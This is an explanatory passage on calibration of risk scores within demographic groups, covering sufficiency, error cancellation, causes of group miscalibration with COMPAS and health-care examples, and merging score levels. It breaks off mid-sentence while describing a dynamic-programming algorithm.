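# Calibration within groups: when a predictor that is calibrated overall can be calibrated in every group, and when no merging of its scores will do it

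## What does it mean for a predictor to be calibrated overall and within each group?

A predictor takes information about a person and returns a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that the person has or will have some outcome, such as a disease, a new arrest or the qualifications for a job. Hospitals, courts and employers use such scores to decide whom to treat, detain or interview. Users tend to ask, at a minimum, that the scores be calibrated. A predictor is calibrated overall if, among all the people with a score of 30%, 30% turn out to have the outcome, and likewise for every other score it gives.

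Overall calibration concerns the outcome rate among all people with a given score, and it doesn't specify how the outcomes are distributed among them. Suppose 1,000 people have a score of 0.30, with 500 in group A and 500 in group B.

| | People with a score of 0.30 | Of these, have the outcome | Outcome rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 125 | 0.25 |
| Group B | 500 | 175 | 0.35 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 300 | 0.30 |

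The bottom row shows perfect calibration overall, but the score is five percentage points too high for group A and five too low for group B. An auditor who checks only the bottom row will miss both errors. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) give a more extreme example in *Beyond calibration*. A calibrated classifier assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a set of people, but everybody in one subgroup has cancer and only 20% of another do. If the two subgroups are the same size, 0.6 is exactly their average rate, yet it is 40 percentage points too low for the first and 40 too high for the second.

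### Calibration within groups, and sufficiency

Each person in the population belongs to exactly one group, defined for instance by sex or citizenship. The predictor may or may not use group membership when it assigns a score. A group's base rate is the fraction of its members who have the outcome, whatever their scores.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, stated the stronger requirement in terms of bins. A predictor sorts people into bins and labels each bin with a score. Calibration within groups then requires that, in every bin, the members of each group have the outcome at the rate on the label. Write $S$ for the score, $Z$ for the group and $Y = 1$ for having the outcome. There are three properties to keep apart:

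- Overall calibration: $P(Y=1 \mid S=a) = a$ for every score $a$.
- Calibration within groups: $P(Y=1 \mid S=a, Z=z) = a$ for every score $a$ and every group $z$ with members at that score.
- Sufficiency: $P(Y=1 \mid S=a, Z=z) = P(Y=1 \mid S=a)$ for the same scores and groups.

Sufficiency means that once the score is known, group membership adds nothing to the prediction. People with the same score must have the same outcome rate in every group, but that rate need not equal the score. If 45% of the people with a score of 0.30 have the outcome, in group A and in group B alike, the predictor satisfies sufficiency at that score but is miscalibrated. This can be corrected simply by changing the score from 0.30 to 0.45. Benger and Ligett (2026) state in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* that calibration within groups implies sufficiency, and that a predictor satisfying sufficiency can be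 calibrated within groups by relabelling its scores.

Calibration within groups is equivalent to sufficiency and overall calibration together, as *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) also observes. If members of every group with score $a$ have the outcome at rate $a$, then the rate at that score does not depend on the group, which is sufficiency. The rate for everyone with that score is an average of the group rates, so it is also $a$, which is overall calibration. Conversely, sufficiency gives all groups the same rate at each score, and overall calibration makes that rate equal to the score.

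A predictor that is calibrated overall can fail to be calibrated within groups only if people from different groups with the same score have the outcome at different rates. It is therefore enough to compare those rates between groups at each score.

The literature uses the word "calibration" inconsistently. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, point out that earlier papers used it for both sufficiency and calibration within groups. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, treats sufficiency as a weaker version of calibration within groups, one that doesn't require the outcome rate to equal the score. A reader who sees a score described as "calibrated by race" has to check which of the two the writer meant.

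Hu also points out that only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group that one could define, because for any other predictor one can form a group from just the people it gets wrong. For example, the people who score 0.30 and do have the outcome form a group whose outcome rate is 1. Calibration within groups therefore always refers to a particular list of groups, which somebody has to choose.

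### Why the groups' errors cancel

Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers*, work with predictors that give only finitely many scores. The restriction costs little, since by their account it is impossible to find a calibrated predictor with a continuous spread of scores from data, however much data one has. They also assume that the true frequencies are known, which sets sampling error aside. Their setup needs four quantities, written here with letters that are easier to remember than theirs:

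- $a_i$ is the $i$-th score level, with the levels in increasing order, $a_1 < a_2 < \dots < a_n$.
- $w_i$ is the weight of that level, the fraction of the population whose score is $a_i$.
- $s_{i,z}$ is the group share, the fraction of the people at level $i$ who belong to group $z$.
- $r_{i,z}$ is the group outcome rate, the fraction of group $z$'s members at level $i$ who have the outcome.

Now count the people at level $i$ who have the outcome. A fraction $s_{i,z}$ of the people there belong to group $z$, and a fraction $r_{i,z}$ of those have the outcome, so group $z$ contributes $s_{i,z} r_{i,z}$ to the rate at that level. Add up the groups, and overall calibration requires the total to equal the score:

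$$a_i = \sum_z s_{i,z}\, r_{i,z}$$

The overall score is the share-weighted average of the group rates. Because the shares at a level add up to 1, one can move everything to one side:

$$\sum_z s_{i,z}\,(a_i - r_{i,z}) = 0$$

Each term in brackets is one group's error, positive where the score is too high for the group. The errors, weighted by the groups' shares, sum to zero at every score, so if a predictor is calibrated overall, none of its scores can be too high for every group or too low for every group. With two groups, each score is either right for both or too high for one and too low for the other.

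*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026), a guide to clinical prediction models, includes a worked example of the identity. The population has 50 men and 50 women, and the model gives only the scores 0.2 and 0.8.

| Score $a_i$ | Weight $w_i$ | Group | Share $s_{i,z}$ | Outcome rate $r_{i,z}$ | Score minus rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Men | 0.8 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
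| 0.2 | 0.5 | Women | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | Men | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | Women | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

At the upper level, 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.8, and at the lower level, 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. The predictor is therefore exactly calibrated overall, but none of the four group rates equals the score at its level.

### The smaller group carries the larger error

The errors in that table are lopsided, and the identity explains by how much. Take a level with two groups. One has share $s$ and outcome rate $r$; the other has share $1-s$ and outcome rate $r + g$, where $g$ is the gap between them. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, use the same gap as their measure of miscalibration within groups at a given score. The score has to be the average of the two rates:

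$$a = s\,r + (1-s)(r+g) = r + (1-s)\,g$$

So the group with share $s$ is off by $(1-s)g$, and the other group is off by the rest of the gap, $s\,g$. If $s = 0.2$ and $g = 0.1$, the minority's error is 0.08 and the majority's is 0.02.

Suppose 1,000 people have a score of 0.30. The 200 who belong to the minority have the outcome at a rate of 0.22, which is 44 people where the score predicts 60. The other 800 have it at a rate of 0.32, which is 256 people where the score predicts 240. Both groups are 16 people away from the prediction, but the minority has a quarter as many members, so its error as a rate is four times as large (0.08 against 0.02). In general the ratio is $(1-s)/s$, where $s$ is the minority's share of the people with that score. A group that makes up 5% of them has 19 times the error of the rest, and as its share shrinks towards zero, its error approaches the entire gap between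 the two groups' rates.

This would happen even if the predictor's designers had no malice and knew every frequency exactly, because the larger group dominates the average and pulls the score towards its own rate.

What matters is a group's share of the people at a given score level, which can be very different from its share of the population. In the clinical example, men and women are equally numerous, but few men have a high score and few women have a low one. The model is therefore off by 0.4 for men at the upper level and for women at the lower one. With a treatment threshold of 0.5, treating no men would be better than following the model, because only 40% of the men above the threshold have the outcome. Among women below the threshold, 60% have the outcome, so it would be better to treat every woman. For the two sexes together, the model does better than treating everyone or treating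 no one.

Okati and colleagues describe a case in which a predictor "systematically undervalues" one group's chances relative to another's. Formally, one group has a lower outcome rate than the other at every score level. The undervalued group is the one with the higher outcome rate. At each level, both groups get the same score, which lies between their rates, so it is too low for the group with the higher rate and too high for the other. The condition compares outcome rates at the same score, not the scores themselves or the groups' base rates. A group whose members mostly have low scores can have the lower base rate and still have the higher outcome rate at each level. Whether a score that is too high helps or hurts someone depends on the outcome being predicted. Overestimating the chance that an applicant is qualified helps the applicant, while overestimating the chance that a defendant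 will be arrested again hurts the defendant.

The imbalance can be large in a real system. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited a commercial score that health systems use to enrol patients in care-management programmes. They used public synthetic data with 48,784 patient-years, 11% of them from Black patients. The score was built to predict cost, so they converted it into a predicted number of chronic conditions. Across all patients, the average prediction was 1.35 conditions and the observed average was 1.36. But the score under-predicted Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than White patients'. If the other 89% of records are treated as a single group whose errors cancel those for Black patients, the score under-predicted by about 0.58 conditions for the average Black patient and over-predicted by about 0.07 for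 the average patient in the other group. The same arithmetic applies here as for a gap $g$ at one level, although this gap is an average over all scores and the outcome is a count rather than a yes or no.

Summary statistics can obscure a large calibration error in a small group. When Elzayn and Goldin combine the gaps at different scores into one number, they weight each gap by $w_i\,s(1-s)$. This suits their purpose of relating the total to other quantities, but $s(1-s)$ falls from 0.25 when the groups are equal to about 0.02 when one has a share of 2%. The smaller group's scores are then off by almost the full gap, yet that gap counts for less than a tenth as much as the same gap between equal groups.

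General guarantees are weaker for small groups too. Liu and colleagues bound a score's calibration error within a group in terms of how much worse the score predicts than the best possible score based on both the person's features and the group. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's share of the population, so it is twice as loose for a group of 20% as for one of 80%. The score may still be well calibrated in a small group, but good average predictions are weaker evidence of this because a large error there adds little to the total.

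### A constant score is calibrated, and nearly useless

Calibration alone is a weak requirement. A predictor that ignores everything about a person and gives everyone the population's outcome rate, say 0.30, is calibrated overall, because 30% of the people at its only score level have the outcome.

The constant predictor gives everyone the same score, so each group's outcome rate at that score is the group's base rate. It is calibrated within groups if and only if the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues put everyone in one bin in this way to show that calibration within groups is easy to achieve when base rates are equal, though they concede that the result is not very informative.

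When a predictor is calibrated within groups, each group's average score equals its base rate, the fraction of the group who have the outcome. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation*, a blog post on the fairness criteria, derives this in a few lines. A group's average score is the sum of the scores, each weighted by the fraction of the group who receive it. Under calibration within groups, each score equals the outcome rate among the group's members who receive it, so the sum is also the group's base rate. A constant score has the same average in every group, so it cannot be calibrated within two groups whose base rates differ.

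Comparing each group's average score with its base rate is a quick test of calibration within groups. In the clinical example, the men's average score is 0.32 and their base rate is 0.16, while the women's average score is 0.68 and their base rate is 0.84. So the predictor fails, and there is no need to check each score level. A predictor could pass and still be miscalibrated within a group, because its errors at different score levels can offset one another.

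If group membership is known, the constant predictor can be made calibrated within groups by changing each person's score to the base rate of their own group. The resulting predictor, which Liu and colleagues call "pathological," meets the definition only technically, because it cannot distinguish between members of the same group.

These predictors lack fineness, meaning that they give few distinct scores. *Improving Screening Processes via Calibrated Subset Selection* (Wang, Joachims and Gomez Rodriguez, 2022) shows how fineness helps an employer who wants a shortlist with a certain expected number of qualified people. Suppose 30 of 100 applicants are qualified and the employer wants 10 qualified people on the list. If every applicant has a score of 0.30, the employer can only pick at random and needs about 33 names. A predictor that gives half the applicants a score of 0.5 and the other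 half 0.1 is just as well calibrated, but with it the employer needs only 20 names from the upper half, and with a perfect predictor only 10.

The general result rests on a relation that Wang and colleagues call dominance. A calibrated predictor F dominates a calibrated predictor G if any two people with the same score under F also have the same score under G, so F's scores separate people at least as finely as G's. The best shortlists from F are then never longer, in expectation, than the best from G.

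Counting scores is a cruder way to compare predictors than dominance. A predictor that gives the scores 0.29, 0.30 and 0.31 has more scores than one that gives only 0 and 1 and is always right, but no one would prefer it. The count is more reliable when one predictor is made by merging another's score levels, since the original then dominates the merged version and merging can only lose distinctions. Okati and colleagues use the count in that setting, where keeping the most levels means changing the original predictor the least.

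## Why do people with the same score have different outcome rates in different groups?

A predictor that is calibrated overall can overestimate the outcome rate in one group and underestimate it in another. This has four common causes. Developers may leave out a feature that matters, or use one that predicts the outcome better in one group than in another. They may train the score on a substitute for the outcome its users care about. And if the score is a noisy measure, two groups with different averages will have different outcome rates at every score, even when nobody has made a mistake.

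### A relevant feature is missing

Suppose an employer scores job applicants by a test alone. Among applicants with a particular test result, 60% of those with experience in the trade would do the job well, compared with 20% of those without it, and these rates are the same in both groups. In group A, half of the applicants with that result have experience, so their success rate is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 40%. In group B, only a quarter have experience, so the rate is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 30%. Group membership predicts success only because it carries information about experience that the score lacks.

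The gap is the product of two differences. The share of people with experience differs by 0.25 between the groups, and experience changes the success rate by 0.4, so the gap is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. If either difference is zero, there is no gap, so a score can omit a lot of relevant information and still satisfy sufficiency. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that scores loan applicants by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. If Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default at similar rates, a given score means the same for both groups, although it is a poor guide to any individual.

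Sex is their main example of a harmful omission. In many US jurisdictions, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, ages and substance use, so a risk score built from those features alone overstates the risk for women. This happens whether or not anyone knows why the sexes differ, because sex is a proxy for whatever the score doesn't measure, much as group membership was a proxy for experience. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use separate tools for men and women for this reason.

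### The same feature predicts differently

A feature can be included in the score and still predict the outcome differently in different groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of subgroup validity, a term from the economist Ian Ayres. One cause is poor data. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 200 have a family history of some disease. Of people with a family history, 30% get the disease, compared with 10% of people without one. Everyone in group A reports their history correctly, but half of the people in group B who have a family history don't know about it and report none.

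| People who report no family history | Number | Get the disease | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 80 | 10.0% |
| Group B | 900 | 110 | 12.2% |
| Everyone | 1,700 | 190 | 11.2% |

A group-blind score gives all 1,700 people 11.2%. That is too high for group A and too low for group B, because 100 of the 900 people in group B have a family history.

*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* reports that a race-blind score underpredicted risk for Black participants. When the researchers added race to the model, its calibration improved, and Black participants went from 66.1% to 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk. The researchers attributed the error to racial differences in how completely family history was recorded. A missing feature could have produced the same pattern, so they repeated the analysis with additional controls such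 as age and sex, and the result held. This makes incomplete family histories the likelier explanation, though such checks can't rule out a feature that nobody recorded.

A score that is calibrated in every group can also lose calibration later, when the outcome becomes more common in one of them. Suppose a score of 0.30 is correct in both groups while both have a base rate of 20%. Group B's base rate then rises to 30%, but scores are distributed as before among people with the outcome and among people without it. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the outcome at every score in group B are multiplied by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old, (0.3/0.7) / (0.2/0.8) = 1.71. At a score of 0.30, the odds rise from 0.43 to 0.73, so the outcome rate is now 42% in group B and still 30% in group A. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) tested several training methods on data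 whose base rates differed from those in training, and the gap between the groups' average errors grew under every method.

### The score predicts a substitute for the outcome

Developers can train a score only on recorded outcomes. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but the records show who was arrested or charged. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that US police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offence, especially for minor ones such as drug use. Developers often respond by predicting arrests for violent crime, where they expect the distortion to be smaller.

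A substitute of this kind can hide a real difference between groups. Suppose that police arrest 30% of the people with a certain score in both group A and group B, and never arrest an innocent person. If they catch 60% of the reoffenders with that score in group A and 75% in group B, then 50% of the people with that score in group A reoffended, compared with 40% in group B. The arrest data are still consistent with sufficiency, because the arrest rates are equal. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates the same problem. In the group it plots, the predictor stayed calibrated to the recorded outcome at every level of bias in that outcome, but its calibration to the true outcome got steadily worse as the bias increased.

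The best-known real example is the American health-care score that Modenesi and colleagues audited. It selects patients for programmes that offer extra appointments and dedicated nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had earlier studied the score at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

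The programme was for the patients with the greatest health needs, but the developers had trained the score to predict the cost of care. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score, mainly by counting their active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of the patients who receive extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

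An audit against cost would have found little wrong. As Modenesi and colleagues note, the score was roughly calibrated for cost across racial groups. The averages for all patients in the study help explain how it could be accurate about cost and so misleading about health:

| Average per patient-year | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Active chronic conditions | 1.20 | 1.90 |
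| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Black patients cost 12% more than White patients but had 58% more chronic conditions. Care cost about $4,400 per condition for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients. The researchers attribute the difference to unequal access to care, which fits the fact that Black patients had fewer routine appointments and more emergencies. If a Black patient and a White patient are equally ill, the Black patient will tend to cost less, so an accurate prediction of cost will give the Black patient a lower score.

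The number of chronic conditions is itself a substitute for need, because it includes only conditions that doctors have diagnosed. People with poor access to care are more likely to have undiagnosed conditions, so the count probably understates the gap. The researchers also found that Black patients had more signs of uncontrolled illness than White patients with the same score, which a difference in diagnosis alone would not explain.

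Changing the target provided the strongest evidence that the choice of target had caused the bias. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in a national data set of more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a score that predicted a combination of cost and health, which removed more than four-fifths of the bias by one measure.

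### The score is noisy and the groups' averages differ

Even a test with none of these defects can have different outcome rates in two groups at the same score. Suppose a test measures ability $\theta$ with some random error, so that a person's score is $S = \theta + \varepsilon$. The error averages zero and has the same spread in both groups. Within each group, ability has a normal distribution with the same variance, but the groups have different means. The test's reliability, written $\rho$ here because $r$ already stands for outcome rates, is the fraction of the variance of scores within a group that comes from real differences in ability:

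$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(\theta) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

To estimate someone's ability from their score, start from the mean $\mu$ of their group and move towards the score. The regression slope gives the right distance to move. It is the covariance of ability and score divided by the variance of the score, and since the error is independent of ability, this is just $\rho$. The estimate is therefore $\mu + \rho(S - \mu)$, or

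$$E[\theta \mid S, \text{group}] = \rho S + (1-\rho)\,\mu$$

This is Kelley's formula, after the psychologist Truman Kelley, who worked on it in the 1920s. If the test is perfectly reliable, $\rho = 1$ and the group mean drops out of the formula. With an unreliable test, a high score is partly luck, so the best estimate lies closer to the group mean. People from the group with the lower mean needed more luck, on average, to reach the same score.

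Now subtract the formula for the lower group from the formula for the higher one. The score cancels, and what remains is

$$(1-\rho)\,(\mu_{\text{high}} - \mu_{\text{low}})$$

If the reliability is 0.8 and the group means differ by 0.5, the lower group's expected ability is (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.1 lower at every score. If the reliability were 0.5, it would be 0.25 lower.

To turn expected ability into an outcome rate, suppose that ability has a standard deviation of 1 in each group, that the group means are 0 and −0.5, and that a person is qualified if their ability is above 1. Among people from one group with the same score, ability varies around the Kelley estimate with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, about 0.45. The table gives the results for two groups of equal size.

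| Score | Expected ability, higher group | Expected ability, lower group | Qualified, higher group | Qualified, lower group | Lower group's share of people with this score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 1.3% | 0.7% | 48% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 32.7% | 25.1% | 38% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 91.0% | 86.8% | 29% |

The gap in ability is the same in each row, but the gap in outcome rates is largest in the middle, where many people are close to the cut-off.

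The last column follows from the shape of the normal distribution. Scores in both groups have the same variance $v$, here 1/0.8 = 1.25. Write $d$ for the difference between the means and $m$ for the point halfway between them. Dividing one normal density by the other gives the ratio of lower-group to higher-group members at a score $S$:

$$\frac{f_{\text{low}}(S)}{f_{\text{high}}(S)} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d}{v}\,(S - m)\right)$$

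The ratio falls by the same percentage with each additional point of score. In the example, $d/v = 0.4$, so each point cuts the ratio by about a third. Unequal group sizes multiply the ratio by the same factor at every score, so it still falls as the score rises.

So the lower group has a lower outcome rate at every score, and its share of the people with each score falls as the score rises. Together these rule out any repair by merging score levels. If each score is relabelled with the outcome rate for everyone who has it, the falling share also means that the lower group's error makes up more of the gap between the two groups' outcome rates at higher scores. At a score of 2, the relabelled score is 3.0 percentage points too high for the lower group and 1.2 points too low for the higher one.

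Both patterns depend on the variances being equal. If ability varies more in the lower group, that group's share starts to rise again at very high scores. Scores are also more reliable in that group, because the same error is a smaller part of the total variance. The gap in expected ability therefore changes with the score and can reverse.

Such a gap does not prove that a test is biased. This test measures ability in the same way in both groups, since people with an ability of 1 have an average score of 1 whichever group they belong to. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) cites a proof by the psychologist Roger Millsap that, apart from some unusual cases, a test with this property cannot also predict equally well for groups that differ in ability. The paper suggests that this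 effect may partly explain the common finding that minority groups with lower average scores on cognitive tests later perform somewhat worse than the majority's regression line predicts.

Borsboom and colleagues think psychologists should keep measurement invariance and give up equal prediction. One of their reasons is that a test designer could equalise the predictions by adding questions that are biased against the lower-scoring group. In the example above, those questions would have to lower the score of everyone in that group by 0.125 points, whatever their ability. That seems a perverse way to remove bias. But an employer who uses the scores to predict performance still has a problem, because two applicants with the same score, one from each group, have different expected abilities, and the score alone does not show this.

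### COMPAS scores for men and women

COMPAS, a commercial tool developed by Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to later criminal records. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) gives the counts by race. Downey's *Fairness by Gender* compares men and women among the same 7,214 defendants. In both analyses, a high rating means a score of 5 or more, and the outcome is a new charge within two years.

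| Group | High rating | Of these, new charge | Low rating | Of these, new charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2,726 | 1,732 (63.5%) | 3,093 | 1,021 (33.0%) |
| Women | 591 | 303 (51.3%) | 804 | 195 (24.3%) |
| Black defendants | 2,174 | 1,369 (63.0%) | 1,522 | 532 (35.0%) |
| White defendants | 854 | 505 (59.1%) | 1,600 | 461 (28.8%) |

Women have a lower outcome rate than men in both categories. They also make up a smaller share of defendants rated high (17.8%) than of those rated low (20.6%), as the lower group does in the normal model. COMPAS scores are not probabilities, but we can treat the overall rate in each category as its score. The score for the high category is then 61.4%, which is 10.1 percentage points too high for women and 2.2 points too low for men. The error is larger for women because there are fewer of them.

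Lower scores among women within each of the two broad categories could explain only part of the gap, because women also reoffended less often than men with the same score. Downey found that women were substantially less likely than men to face a new charge at every score from 1 to 10. Among defendants with a score of 7, Corbett-Davies and Goel put the rate below 50% for women and above 60% for men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, and a difference of about two points held across the scale. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

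The rates also differ by race, but less than they do by sex. The gap for the high rating is 3.8 percentage points by race and 12.3 by sex. For the low rating, the gap of 6.1 points by race is not far below the 8.8 points by sex.

ProPublica's data contain an error that affects all these percentages. Barenstein (2019) showed in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that the two-year data wrongly include 998 people whose scores date from after April 1, 2014. ProPublica dropped people it could not follow for two years if they had no new charge, but kept them if they had one. Correcting this lowers the overall rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. Among defendants with a high rating, the rate falls to 55% for Black defendants and 49% for white defendants. Estimating the corrected rates for men and women requires an assumption about who the extra people were. If, within each rating, they split between men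 and women in the same proportion as all defendants with a new charge, the corrected rates are about 55% for men and 42% for women with a high rating, and 25% and 18% with a low one. For the high rating, the gap by sex stays at 12 to 13 points, while the gap by race grows from about 4 points to about 6.

These findings all concern scores that are more than ten years old. Downey's *Algorithmic Fairness* repeated the comparison by sex in 2025 but used the same data, and the 2026 audit of the health-care score by Modenesi and colleagues used synthetic records. Neither is evidence about how the current versions of these tools perform.

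The counts give a clue to why the gap by sex was larger. In ProPublica's data, the base rates differ about as much by sex (47% for men and 36% for women) as by race (51% for Black and 39% for white defendants). But the scores differ much more by race than by sex. Among Black defendants 59% had a high rating, compared with 35% of white defendants, while the figures for men and women were 47% and 42%. The features in COMPAS evidently accounted for most of the difference in new charges between Black and white defendants, but much less of the difference between men and women. The rest remained as a gap between men and women with the same score, as one would expect if sex, or something closely related to it, was the missing feature. Larson and colleagues found a further sign of this. Among defendants of the same age and race, with similar criminal records and the same later outcome, women were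 19% more likely than men to have a medium or high score.

However, new charges are only a proxy for new crimes, and Downey warns that the chance of a charge probably depends on a defendant's race. The similar rates for Black and white defendants could therefore hide a difference in actual reoffending. Likewise, if police and prosecutors were less likely to charge women than men for the same offence, the gap between the sexes would be smaller for crimes than for charges.

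## When can merging score levels make a predictor calibrated in each group?

When a score is too high for one group and too low for another, one possible fix is to merge it with a neighbouring score and give everyone at the two levels their joint average. This requires no new data and no information about anyone's group. It can work even when one group has a lower outcome rate at every score. The 1,600 people in this table are split equally between two groups, L (for lower) and H (for higher).

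| Level | Score | Members of L | Outcome rate in L | Members of H | Outcome rate in H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.133 | 100 | 0.10 | 200 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 300 | 0.30 | 200 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.533 | 100 | 0.50 | 200 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.720 | 300 | 0.70 | 200 | 0.75 |

The predictor is calibrated overall, but each of its four scores is too high for group L and too low for group H. Levels 1 and 2 together contain 400 members of each group. The outcome occurs in 10 + 90 = 100 of those in L and 30 + 70 = 100 of those in H, a rate of 0.25 in both groups. At levels 3 and 4 together, it occurs in 260 out of 400 in each group, a rate of 0.65. A predictor that gives a score of 0.25 at levels 1 and 2 and 0.65 at levels 3 and 4 is therefore calibrated within both groups.

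### Partitions, cells and ranks

Okati and colleagues set up the general problem as follows. A partition sorts the score levels into sets, or cells, and everyone in a cell gets the average of its scores, weighted by the number of people at each level. With $w_i$ again for the fraction of the population at level $i$, the score of a cell $C$ is

$$a_C = \frac{\sum_{i \in C} w_i\, a_i}{\sum_{i \in C} w_i}$$

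Merging score levels preserves overall calibration. A fraction $a_i$ of the people at level $i$ have the outcome, so the numerator of the new score is the fraction of the population who are in the cell and have the outcome. The denominator is the fraction who are in the cell. The new score is therefore the outcome rate of the cell as a whole, whichever levels it contains.

The definition allows a cell to contain levels that are far apart, but merging them can reverse the ranking of some people. In the example, merging level 1 with level 4, and level 2 with level 3, gives the first cell a score of 0.50 and the second a score of 0.40. People at level 1, who had the lowest score, now rank above people at level 3. An employer would find it hard to explain this to the applicants at level 3.

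Okati and colleagues therefore concentrate on contiguous partitions, whose cells contain only neighbouring levels. They show that these are the partitions that never reverse two people's ranks (leaving aside cells that happen to have the same average). There are also far fewer of them. A contiguous partition keeps or removes each of the $n-1$ boundaries between levels, so there are $2^{n-1}$. With ten levels, 512 of the 115,975 possible partitions are contiguous.

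Several contiguous partitions may be calibrated within groups. In the example, putting all four levels in one cell also works, because both groups have a base rate of 0.45, but it gives everyone the same score. Okati and colleagues look for the calibrated partition with the most cells.

### The exact condition

A group's outcome rate in a cell is the average of its rates at the cell's levels, weighted by where the group's own members are. Write $p_{i,z}$ for the fraction of group $z$'s members in the cell who are at level $i$. Then

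$$r_{C,z} = \sum_{i \in C} p_{i,z}\, r_{i,z}$$

A partition is calibrated in every group if and only if, in every cell, all the groups with members there have the same outcome rate. Equal rates are enough because merging preserves overall calibration.

Okati and colleagues don't analyse when the rates in a cell will match. The following split of the gap between two groups is not in their paper, but it needs only the definitions above. (Demographers use the same device to compare death rates in populations of different ages.) Imagine that H's members were spread over the cell's levels in the same way as L's, but kept their own outcome rates. Their rate in the cell would be $\sum p_{i,L}\, r_{i,H}$. Add this quantity to the gap, subtract it again, and collect terms:

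$$r_{C,H} - r_{C,L} = \underbrace{\sum_{i \in C} p_{i,L}\,(r_{i,H} - r_{i,L})}_{\text{rate effect}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{i \in C} (p_{i,H} - p_{i,L})\, r_{i,H}}_{\text{composition effect}}$$

The rate effect is the part of the gap due to different outcome rates at the same level. The composition effect is the part due to the groups' different spread over the levels. Giving L's members the same spread over the levels as H's is an equally good way to calculate the effects, and it can divide the gap slightly differently but leaves the total unchanged. Merging calibrates the predictor in each group only where the two effects add up to zero.

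In the lower cell of the example, a quarter of L's members are at level 1 and three quarters are at level 2. If H's members were spread the same way, their rate would be 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.30. The rate effect is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05. But H's members are divided evenly between the two levels, which lowers their rate to 0.25, so the composition effect is −0.05. The upper cell has the same two effects.

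If L has the lower rate at every level, the rate effect is positive in every cell, and only a negative composition effect can cancel it. L's members must then be concentrated at the levels of each cell where H's rate is high. Outcome rates normally rise with the score, so the group with the lower rates must tend to have the higher scores within each cell. This requirement is strange, and the noisy test described earlier has the opposite pattern. If L makes up the same share of people at every level, the composition effect is zero in every cell and no merge can succeed. The impossibility proposition of Okati and colleagues covers this case.

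Merging can also succeed when the gap changes sign. If L has the lower rate at one level and the higher rate at the next, the rate effect for the two levels together can be zero without any contribution from the groups' spread.

A cell with a single level has no composition effect, so every level with a gap must be merged with at least one other. If all $n$ levels have gaps, a calibrated partition has at most $n/2$ cells, and so at most $n/2$ scores. The example reaches this limit.

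The limit is much tighter when the levels are close together, because the composition effect cannot exceed the difference between H's highest and lowest rates in the cell. Suppose H's rates rise by one percentage point per level and L's rates are five points lower at every level. If both groups have members at every level, a cell must contain at least seven levels before the two effects can cancel. A predictor with 100 such levels can then keep at most 14 scores, and a finer score would not make the repair any easier.

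### Finding the best partition

With 100 levels there are $2^{99}$ contiguous partitions, too many to check one by one. Okati and colleagues' Algorithm 3 instead uses dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem first and uses the stored answers to solve larger ones. This works because the condition on a cell involves only the levels in that cell. If the last cell of a calibrated partition starts at level $i$, the cells before it must form a calibrated partition of levels 1 to $i-1$, and it is enough to consider the one with the most cells.

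The algorithm moves up through the levels. At each level $r$, it stores the best calibrated partition of levels 1 to $r$, or records that none exists. To find it, it does the following:

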